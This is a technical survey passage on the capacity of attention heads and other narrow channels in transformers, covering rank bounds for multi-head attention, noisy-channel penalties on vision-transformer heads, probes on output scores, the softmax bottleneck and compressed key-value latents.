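Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studies this requirement with a task called relational graph recognition. The task has $m$ items, each with a fixed vector of width $d$, and $m'$ relations, each pointing from one item to another. The layer receives some of the items and must identify every relation among them. For instance, if "Paris" points to "France", the layer must detect this whenever both are present, whatever else is in the input. The layer has to store the relations in its query and key matrices.

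Adler measures the layer's size by its total key dimension, $D_K = H d_h$, for $H$ heads of width $d_h$. In the main model, a relation counts as present if the highest score across heads exceeds a threshold. Adding the scores instead would make $H$ heads of width $d_h$ equivalent to one head of width $H d_h$.

The lower bound comes from counting. The query and key matrices contain $2dD_K$ weights. If each weight holds $b$ bits, they can represent at most about $2^{2bdD_K}$ different graphs. There are $\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$ ways to choose $m'$ relations, and the layer needs different weights for each, so

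$$D_K \ge \frac{1}{2bd}\log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{m'} \quad\text{and hence}\quad D_K = \Omega\!\left(\frac{m'}{d}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}\right)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least of this order". Adler proves the same bound for weights of unlimited precision if their size is bounded and every score clears the threshold by a fixed margin.

For example, let 4,096 items each point to one other item, with vectors of width 256. Then $m'/d$ is 16 and $\log_2(m^2/m')$ is 12, so the layer needs about 192 key dimensions if we set the constant to 1.

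### Why several heads help with a single target

Adler also constructs layers that match this bound up to a constant when every item points to one target and every target has one source. Each item receives a signature, a random string of +1s and −1s. Its key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its target. Matching signatures of length $d_h$ score $d_h$, while mismatched ones typically score within $\sqrt{d_h}$ of zero. The signatures separate all the pairs if their length is a sufficiently large multiple of $\log m$.

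4,096 vectors of width 256 cannot all be perpendicular. Two random ones have a dot product of about 1/16 in size, so a query contains the right signature plus about 1/16 of every other signature that the head stores. These fragments add up to about 4 times the size of the right signature if one head stores all 4,096, and to about the same size if it stores only 256. The keys have the same problem, so the interference in the scores is 16 times as large for a head that stores all 4,096 as for one that stores 256.

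The construction therefore uses $m/d$ heads, each handling $d$ of the sources and their targets. In the example, 16 heads of width 12 give the total of 192, again with the constant set to 1. Adler's estimate for a single head is $(m/d)^2 \log m$, or 3,072 dimensions.

That last figure needs a correction. With vectors of width 256, $W_QW_K^\top$ is a 256-by-256 matrix, and a head of width 256 can already produce any such matrix. So if a head of width 256 is not enough, no single head is. Adler acknowledges that the estimate applies only to heads built from signatures in this way. But several heads together can use more than 256 key dimensions, which one head cannot, so the lower bound itself implies an advantage for several heads once the formula exceeds 256. With the constant set to 1, this happens at about 5,300 single-target relations.

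For layers with a softmax, the construction needs an extra factor of $\log m$, because the right target must outweigh all the other items in the input. Adler does not know whether this factor is necessary.

### Trained layers in the relational task

Adler then trained layers on the task with up to 4,096 items. The vectors were random and frozen, and most inputs contained 16 items. As the total key dimension grew, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply. In the main experiments, which covered 64 to 512 items, the smallest total key dimension that worked was about $1.19\,(m\log m)/d$, close to the theoretical formula. The best number of heads rose roughly in proportion to $m/d$, and the heads in the smallest successful layers were only 5 to 24 dimensions wide. In denser graphs, the required total key dimension grew with the number of relations, not the number of items.

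A more realistic test used a complete transformer layer with GPT-2's frozen, 768-wide token vectors. Adler assigned each of 6,144 common tokens a random successor. Given a query token and 16 pairs of tokens, the layer had to find the pair containing the query's successor and return the other token in that pair. Each pair was a single vector, the sum of its two tokens' vectors, so the layer never needed to attend to two positions at once.

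At every total key dimension from 64 to 512, some division into several heads did better than a single head. Layers with enough heads approached perfect accuracy as the total reached 512. With a single head and a total of 256 or more, some runs ended with an accuracy near 0 and others near 81%. The runs near 0 must reflect a failure of training, since the layer's capacity was the same in every run. The plateau at 81% could reflect a capacity limit or another training problem. Dividing a total of 64 among eight heads made them too narrow to do well.

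A more important limitation is that the proof keeps the embeddings fixed across all possible graphs. Adler writes that the lower bound still applies if the network learns its embeddings, but if they can adapt to one particular graph, half of each vector can identify the item and the other half can identify the item that points to it. A head can then compare one item's first half with another's second half, so its width needs to grow only with $\log m$. Trained transformers can do something similar because they learn their token vectors, and earlier layers can rearrange these vectors before they reach a head.

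### Tasks that need wide heads

Amsel and colleagues reach the opposite recommendation with a different task. Given a query point and a set of points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, all chosen at random, the layer must return the point closest to the query. A single head of width $d$ can do this for any number of points if $W_QW_K^\top$ is a large multiple of the identity matrix, which makes each point's score proportional to its dot product with the query.

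Narrow heads lose information that the task requires. Suppose the query is (0.28, 0.96) and the two points are (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are −0.35 and 0.94, so the second point is closer to the query. A head of width 1 that uses only the first coordinate computes 0.22 and 0.17, so it wrongly selects the first point.

Adding narrow heads helps very little. Amsel and colleagues prove that, for a fixed permitted error, the number of heads of width $r$ must grow at least as a power of $d/r$, and this power rises as the permitted error shrinks. For very small errors, the required number grows exponentially with how many dimensions each head lacks. The result holds even when there are only two points and each head can compute any function of the query and the $r$ numbers it reads from each point.

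Depth can partly compensate for narrow heads. A random head of width 1 picks the closer of two points slightly more often than chance, so a second layer can take a majority vote among many such heads. This needs on the order of $d^3$ heads and some extra dimensions for counting the votes. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with narrow heads can solve the task for every number of points.

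They also trained standard transformers to find the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions. With one layer, only heads with the full width of 64 learned the task accurately. Even 128 heads of width 32 failed, though they had 64 times as many attention parameters as a single full-width head. With more layers, narrow heads did better but still fell well short.

Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, found a similar limit in six-layer transformers on a task called in-context regression. Each prompt listed random vectors $x_i$ with their values $w \cdot x_i$ for a hidden vector $w$, and the model had to predict the value for a new vector. Models with eight heads failed unless the head width was close to the width of the input vectors, and did well once it was.

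To address the low rank of standard heads, Kuang and colleagues replaced $W_QW_K^\top$ with matrices that have high rank but few parameters. One of their designs, Block Tensor Train, can represent a full-rank 256-by-256 matrix with 8,192 parameters, while a standard head of width 32 uses 16,384 parameters for a matrix of rank 32. The standard head's low rank therefore comes from its design and not from its parameter count alone. In one comparison, a model with eight full-rank heads of this kind learned the regression task at an embedding width of 256, while a standard model with eight heads failed even at 512.

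### Why the results differ

In Adler's task, the items come from a fixed list. The head only has to tell them apart, so the right match can score much higher than the wrong ones. In the task of Amsel and colleagues, every input is new and the differences between scores are small. A random query in 64 dimensions has a dot product with each point of magnitude about 0.125, so the two products typically differ by less than 0.2. Randomly compressing the vectors to 16 dimensions changes each product by about 0.25, which is enough to reverse many comparisons. The same error would rarely matter if the right match scored 1 and the others scored close to 0.

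The two tasks also differ in how the work can be divided among heads. Adler can assign each head some of the items because the list is known in advance. Random points on a sphere can't be divided this way because all directions are equally important, so a narrow head always discards something relevant.

Other tasks depend on the number of heads and hardly at all on their width. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) considers targets that combine the minimum values of several functions over the input, for which one head of width 2 per function is enough. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) covers inputs made of two kinds of token, and its construction with the required number of heads works at any width, even 1.

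Language falls between the two extremes. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, but the vectors in later layers also depend on context. Kuang and colleagues write that language modelling does not seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck. Amsel and colleagues note that their proofs rely on inputs without preferred directions and that text is discrete, so their results may not carry over to language.

### Head count, head width and shared keys

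Amsel and colleagues found that designers have rarely questioned the usual rule. As embedding widths grew from 512 to over 16,000 in the models they list, designers added more heads and kept head widths within a factor of four of the original 64. Adding heads rather than widening them suits a network that stores many relations among familiar items, and Adler gives this as a reason why GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer. For continuous data such as physical measurements, wider heads or high-rank scoring matrices are a better choice.

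The total key dimension usually equals the embedding width, which is 768 in the smaller BERT. With the constant in Adler's lower bound set to 1, one layer of this model could store at most about 39,000 arbitrary single-target relations, and one head could store at most 4,096. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the true constant depends on the precision of the weights.

The best width may also depend on the distance between tokens. Kuang and colleagues trained small language models whose heads used all 64 dimensions for the nearest tokens and as few as 32 for distant ones. These models had a lower loss than standard ones for the same amount of computation. The experiments used six-layer models that predicted text one character at a time, so larger models might not benefit in the same way.

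Many models also share keys between heads to save memory. In multi-query attention, all heads use the same keys and values, and in grouped-query attention, each group of heads has its own set. Sharing doesn't change the rank limit of each head. With 12 heads of width 64 and an embedding width of 768, using one shared key matrix would cut the number of query and key weights to 54% of the usual total. By Adler's counting argument, the maximum number of storable relations would fall by a little under half.

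The actual loss could be greater. In Adler's construction, each head's keys cover only that head's targets, which limits interference. Shared keys would have to cover every target with the same 64 numbers. Adler points out that multi-query attention reduces quality and that grouped-query attention recovers it, which fits this account. But sharing usually affects the values as well as the keys, so the lost quality may not come from the keys alone.

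### Capacity and V-information

Capacity describes what a head or layer could do with some choice of weights, for any input or any set of relations, whereas V-information depends on the particular representations and labels. BERT's heads have the same capacity as those of an untrained transformer with the same design, but the attentional probe extracted far more syntax from BERT.

A capacity limit does not necessarily reduce V-information either. A head of width 64 cannot produce every attention pattern over 128 tokens, but a dependency tree only requires it to select one other word for each word. Similarly, Adler's lower bound covers arbitrary relations, but real relations may be regular. For example, if a single linear map takes every country's vector to its capital's vector, a head can use that map for all countries instead of storing each pair separately.

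Adler's experiments come close to measuring V-information, because each one trains query and key matrices for one set of vectors and one graph, but Adler reports accuracy rather than cross-entropy. The same approach would work on BERT's representations. Researchers could train attentional probes of width 8, 16, 32 and 128 on the same dependency trees and compare them with the existing result for width 64. If a probe of width 16 recovered nearly as many bits as the width-64 probe, head width would not be limiting the syntax a head can extract.

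## Measurements of narrow channels inside networks

The capacity theorems describe what a narrow head could compute with suitable weights. Researchers have also measured what information passes through narrow channels in trained networks. These channels include attention heads with added noise, the output scores, and the compressed vectors from which some newer models compute keys and values.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

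An architectural bottleneck is a limit that comes from a component's form, such as the rank limit of an attention head. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000, is a criterion for a good representation. It rewards a representation $Z$ for information about a target $A$ and penalises it for information about the input $X$:

$$\text{minimise}\quad I(X;Z) - \lambda\, I(Z;A)$$

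Suppose the input is ten fair coin flips and the target is the first flip. A representation that copies all ten flips holds 10 bits about the input and 1 bit about the target. One that copies only the first flip holds 1 bit about each, so it scores better for any $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, a representation that stores nothing scores even better.

Some researchers have proposed that deep networks approach this optimum during training, as their layers discard information that does not help predict the output. Fedzechkina and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for language models. Each layer adds its update to the existing vector, which tends to preserve information, and a general-purpose model has no single target known in advance.

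The trade-off is also hard to measure in a deterministic network. A network that gives every input its own vector loses no mutual information from layer to layer, so it never appears to compress anything. For continuous inputs, $I(X;Z)$ is usually infinite. Rounding the numbers makes it finite, but the result then depends on the rounding. Suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and a layer outputs $x/1000$. Rounded to three decimal places, $x$ has about 10 bits of entropy and the output has 1 bit, even though multiplying the unrounded output by 1,000 recovers $x$ exactly.

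Noise removes the ambiguity by limiting how many values a reader can tell apart. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) therefore trains networks whose attention heads send noisy messages.

### A price on what attention sends

Murphy used a small vision transformer, which divides an image into 196 square patches and treats each patch as a token. It has 12 layers with 3 attention heads each, or 36 in all. It classifies the image by averaging the final patch vectors and applying a linear classifier. As in a language model, only the attention heads can move information between positions.

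He placed a noisy channel after each head. A small encoder network converts the head's update $\Delta$ into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate of a message $z$. The channel draws $z$ at random from that distribution, and a decoder turns it back into an update. Training minimises the classification loss plus a charge for every message:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta \sum \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big]$$

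The sum covers all heads and patches, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the message's distribution is from a fixed standard Gaussian $p(z)$. A head has zero penalty if it sends only noise drawn from $p(z)$ for every patch, but its messages then carry no information.

The charge limits the information because it splits into two parts. If $q(z)$ is the distribution of a head's messages averaged over all patches, then

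$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(\Delta;z) + D_{\text{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the charge is at least the mutual information between the update and the message. Later layers receive only the message, so no component in them, whatever its architecture, can extract more information about the update than this mutual information.

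The bound can be loose. For a single coordinate with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Suppose a head sends a mean of +2 for half the patches and −2 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bound is then 2.32 nats per patch, but the message distinguishes only two cases, so it carries at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

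Murphy trained the models on photographs from 100 categories. With no attention layers, the network classified 69.2% of validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified network. A charge of about one nat for every ten patches, or about 28 bits for a whole image, raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Increasing the charge to about one nat per patch added roughly 2 more points. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the charge, so each further point required a charge several times larger.

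A high $\beta$ also switched most heads off. Murphy counted a head as active if its charge exceeded 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation set. One head was active at $\beta = 10$, four at $\beta = 4$, fourteen at $\beta = 1$ and all 36 at $\beta = 0.01$. The head active at $\beta = 10$ had a charge below 0.5 nats on 99% of patches.

That head seemed to mark patches that resemble others in the same image. To test this, Murphy chose 1,024 patches and pasted copies of each into 4, 16 or 64 other places in its image. Adding more copies moved the head's message further, usually in the same direction. Models trained from two other random starting points also developed such a head. One of the four heads at $\beta = 4$ showed no such effect, so the test does not just detect any disturbance of the image.

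These figures describe networks that learned to limit how much information they send. An ordinary vision transformer isn't trained to do this, so its heads may send far more information to reach the same accuracy. Even with the penalty on information set to zero, the network with noisy channels remained up to about 1 point less accurate than the unmodified one, so the channels themselves slightly reduced accuracy. Murphy trained with the noise because adding it to a finished network, though it would leave the weights unchanged, would make the network run under conditions it never met in training.

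The penalty also differs from the measures in earlier sections by limiting how much information a head sends about anything, rather than about a chosen property. This includes information about the receiving patch's own content, since a patch can attend to itself, so the amount sent between patches may be even smaller.

### What reaches the output scores

In the vision-language experiment described at the beginning, a probe could count background objects from a hidden layer but hardly at all from the scores for "yes" and "no". Fedzechkina and colleagues also gave their linear probes larger sets of output scores. They chose sizes that were multiples of $L$, the number of layers (between 33 and 41 in their three models).

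The table gives the accuracy for the colour of the object in the question, and the average error for the number of background objects:

| Input to the probe | Colour: Qwen3-VL-8B | Colour: LLaVA-7B | Colour: Llama-3.2-11B | Count error: Qwen3-VL-8B | Count error: LLaVA-7B | Count error: Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
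| Top 2 scores | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Top $L$ scores | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Top $2L$ scores | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Top $15L$ scores | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

With about 70 to 80 scores, the probe recovered the colour almost as well as from the best hidden layer. It needed several hundred to do the same for the number of background objects. Many questions name the colour ("Is there a yellow sphere?"), so part of the colour result may come from the question rather than the image. But the probes also did better than chance on attributes the question didn't mention, though they were less accurate on these than on the ones it did.

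We'd expect the growth with the number of scores because the output layer computes each score as a different weighted sum of the same final vector. Anyone with as many independent scores as the vector has numbers could solve for the vector, up to a constant shift if the interface reports probabilities.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also tested the "yes" and "no" scores that each layer would produce if it were the last. They obtained these with the tuned lens, a trained map from each layer's vector to the final layer's vector. This gives $2L$ numbers, as many as in the top $2L$ final scores. Linear probes recovered the colour better from the final scores (0.75 to 0.85, against 0.62 to 0.68), and the count errors were similar. So a user who sees enough final scores may learn about as much as someone who can follow two scores through the model's layers.

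Their claim that even the top two scores predict the level of noise in an image with high accuracy is too strong. The probes' squared error was 0.77 or 0.78, compared with 1.00 for the baseline and 0.01 for the best hidden layer, so the two scores contain only a little linearly readable information about noise.

Commercial services often show only the 20 highest scores for each answer. When the researchers imitated this limit, colour accuracy for the $2L$ set fell to between 0.33 and 0.54, and the count error rose to between 1.54 and 1.60. These results matter for privacy because they show what an outsider could learn from a model's output. Choosing a token is the only step after the scores, so the results do not show what another component could extract.

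### The softmax bottleneck

The output layer is narrow in another sense, because it has to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary from a much smaller number of values. Yang, Dai and colleagues proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) that this can make some predictions impossible.

Let $A$ be the matrix of true log probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token. If the final vector has $d$ numbers, the model's scores form a matrix of rank at most $d$, and the softmax can raise the rank by only 1, as it does for attention weights. If $d$ is smaller than $\text{rank}(A) - 1$, the model must therefore give the wrong distribution in at least one context, however good its earlier layers are. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that $A$ has a high rank for natural language.

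A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the output vectors of four words form a parallelogram, so that "king" plus "woman" equals "queen" plus "man". In every context, the scores of the first two words then have the same sum as those of the other two, which means that

$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})$$

If a context calls for "king" or "woman" with equal probability and excludes "queen" and "man", the model can give "king" and "woman" at most 25% each, because the other two must have at least 50% between them.

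Exact coincidences like this are unlikely for random vectors with many dimensions. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a rather large number of the most likely tokens. Their experiments with random and trained matrices support the theory. They also prove an upper limit on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can specify.

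The geometry of random vectors makes the result plausible. Two random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product with a magnitude of about 1/64. Adding 20 times one token's vector to the final vector raises that token's score by 20 and typically changes another token's score by only about 0.3. A model can therefore set the scores of several tokens almost independently.

The result does not cover the long tail of unlikely tokens, and researchers still describe the bottleneck's practical effect differently. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) states that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice, citing Basri and Jacobs among others.

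*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) accepts that the rank limit need not affect the most likely token. If the final vector has at least two dimensions, a suitable output layer can give the correct token the highest probability and match that probability as closely as desired. The paper argues that the output layer is also a bottleneck for gradients. The gradient that reaches the final vector is $W^\top(p-y)$, where $W$ contains the output vectors, $p$ contains the predicted probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The error $p-y$ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, but it is reduced to $d$ numbers before it reaches the earlier layers. This could affect which weights training finds, even when the best weights would be good enough.

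### Compressed keys and values

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, saves memory by storing one compressed vector, called the latent vector, per token and layer. Each head computes its own keys and values from this vector. An additional key, which bypasses the latent vector, carries information about position. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) gives the sizes as 512 numbers for the latent vector and 64 for the position key.

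S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a small model of this kind to find out what the latent vector keeps. It has 114 million parameters, 24 layers and 8 heads, and it compresses each token's 512 numbers to 128. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then on simple stories, and ran linear probes on the vectors before and after compression. At layer 12, the accuracies were:

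| Property | Possible answers | Full vector | Latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 2 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 7 | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| The token itself | 32,768 | 96.5% | 73.4% |
| Position in the text, in 16 bands | 16 | 37.2% | 21.7% |
| The next token | 32,768 | 40.1% | 19.7% |

S and colleagues conclude that the latent vector preserves content and discards position, but their evidence that it discards position is weak. They call the probe's 21.7% accuracy on position barely above chance, but it is more than three times the chance rate of 6.25%. The full vector did not contain much linearly readable position information either. They do not give the score for always guessing the more common answer, so the result for characters is hard to interpret.

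Accuracy for the token itself also depended strongly on the layer, so a single layer is a poor guide to what the compression loses. The latent vector kept 93.5% of the full vector's accuracy at the first layer, 35.2% at layer 20 and 84.1% at the last.

"Discards" can only mean that a linear reader loses access to the information. The compression multiplies the vector by a 128-by-512 matrix and rescales the result. This can still map each vector in a dataset to a different latent vector, in which case the mutual information does not fall.

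S and colleagues also measured how many directions the compression matrix uses. On average, 59 of the 128 directions accounted for 99% of the sum of its squared singular values, and 17 accounted for 90%. They infer that the latent vector is wider than it needs to be and estimate that narrower ones in some layers would save a further 30% of the stored memory, but they did not train such a model. The singular values do not reflect how much the inputs vary along each direction or how much later computation depends on it, so a direction with a small value may still matter. All the results come from one model and one training run.

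### Counting discrete codes

The previous measurements concern what a channel reveals about a label or about its own input. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, wanted to compare two sets of hidden states with each other: those a model computes while reading a prompt, and those from which it later produces its answer. Such vectors have too many dimensions for a direct estimate of mutual information, so they replaced each set with a single code from a short list. The method has three steps:

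1. Train an encoder to turn a set of hidden states into one vector, replace that vector with the nearest of $K$ learned code vectors, and train a decoder to reconstruct the hidden states from the code.
2. Run the dataset through the model and record which code each of the two sets receives.
3. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together, and calculate the mutual information from these frequencies.

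For example, suppose each side has two codes. If the codes match for 80 of 100 prompts (40 for each code) and differ for the other 20 (10 for each combination), the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

The true mutual information between codes can't exceed the mutual information between the hidden states, because the codes are computed from those states. It also can't exceed $\log_2 K$, which is 6 bits for 64 codes. The estimate can still be too high if many pairs of codes are rare in the data. With 256 codes for the prompt and 64 for the answer, there are 16,384 possible pairs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore report only relative values within each experiment.

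The researchers checked the method on a source with a known amount of information. A variable $A$ takes one of 1,024 values with equal probability, so it has 10 bits of entropy. A second variable $B$ equals $A$ with probability $p$ and otherwise takes one of the other values at random. Their mutual information is 4.0 bits for $p = 0.5$ and 8.5 bits for $p = 0.9$. They assigned each value of $A$ a set of 84,480 numbers from a language model's hidden states and each value of $B$ a vector of 768 numbers, and applied the method without giving it $A$ or $B$.

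The estimates rose with $p$, as the true values do, and came closer to the true curve as $K$ grew. The same happened in two harder versions in which every value had 16 different sets of hidden states. These came from prompts that differed by one word or symbol in the first version, and from unrelated prompts in the second.

The correct ordering is weak evidence, because almost any codes would produce it, even a random grouping of the hidden states. For fixed codes, the joint probabilities at a given $p$ are a mixture of the case where $A$ and $B$ are independent and the case where they are equal. Mutual information is a convex function of the mixing proportion here and is zero when the variables are independent, so it cannot fall as $p$ rises. The improvement with larger $K$ is more informative, but it concerns relationships that differ only in strength. In a real model, relationships may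 also differ in kind, and the codes may preserve one better than another.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied the method to small transformers that find paths through graphs. The prompt lists the graph's links, which include two separate correct paths and at least one decoy that never reaches the goal. When a model trained on next-token prediction gave one correct path, the code for the prompt contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about a decoy. On a task with longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. In an artificial grammar where each symbol depends mostly on its neighbours, information about later predictions fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

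The prompt lists the decoy as well as the correct paths, so the full hidden states contain both. The ratio of 7.6 measures what remains after heavy compression. In that task, the encoder reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original. The unused correct path is evidently more prominent in the hidden states than the decoy, but this does not show that the model considered it as an alternative.

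Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer codes to probes because a probe may learn the task itself. Their encoder avoids this problem because it is trained without labels. But it keeps whatever helps most with reconstruction, so the code could lose a small detail that the next component depends on.

### Matching the reader to the channel

These measurements can be too high or too low, for different reasons. Murphy's charge is an upper bound on the information a head sends, whatever component reads it. Codes lose some of the information that two sets of hidden states share, which lowers the estimate, although errors from counting can raise it. A linear probe measures V-information for linear readers, which may be more or less than the next component could extract.

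A probe could overstate or understate what a head can extract from the latent vector in S and colleagues' model. Their probe for the token itself can use all 128 numbers in the vector, but one head's value path turns them into only 64, so a single head might be able to copy less than the probe found. For relations between words, the probe is too weak because it reads only one token at a time. The position score is also a poor guide to the position information available to a head, because the head receives a separate position key.

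An attentional probe would fit this channel better. A researcher could freeze the latent vectors, train new query and key matrices on dependency trees, and repeat the training with keys computed from the full vectors. If both probes had 48 dimensions for content, like the model's own heads, the difference in V-information would measure how much syntactic information the compression makes unavailable to one head. The loss could be larger for all the heads together, because their content keys could use up to 384 directions of the full vector but have to share the latent vector's 128.
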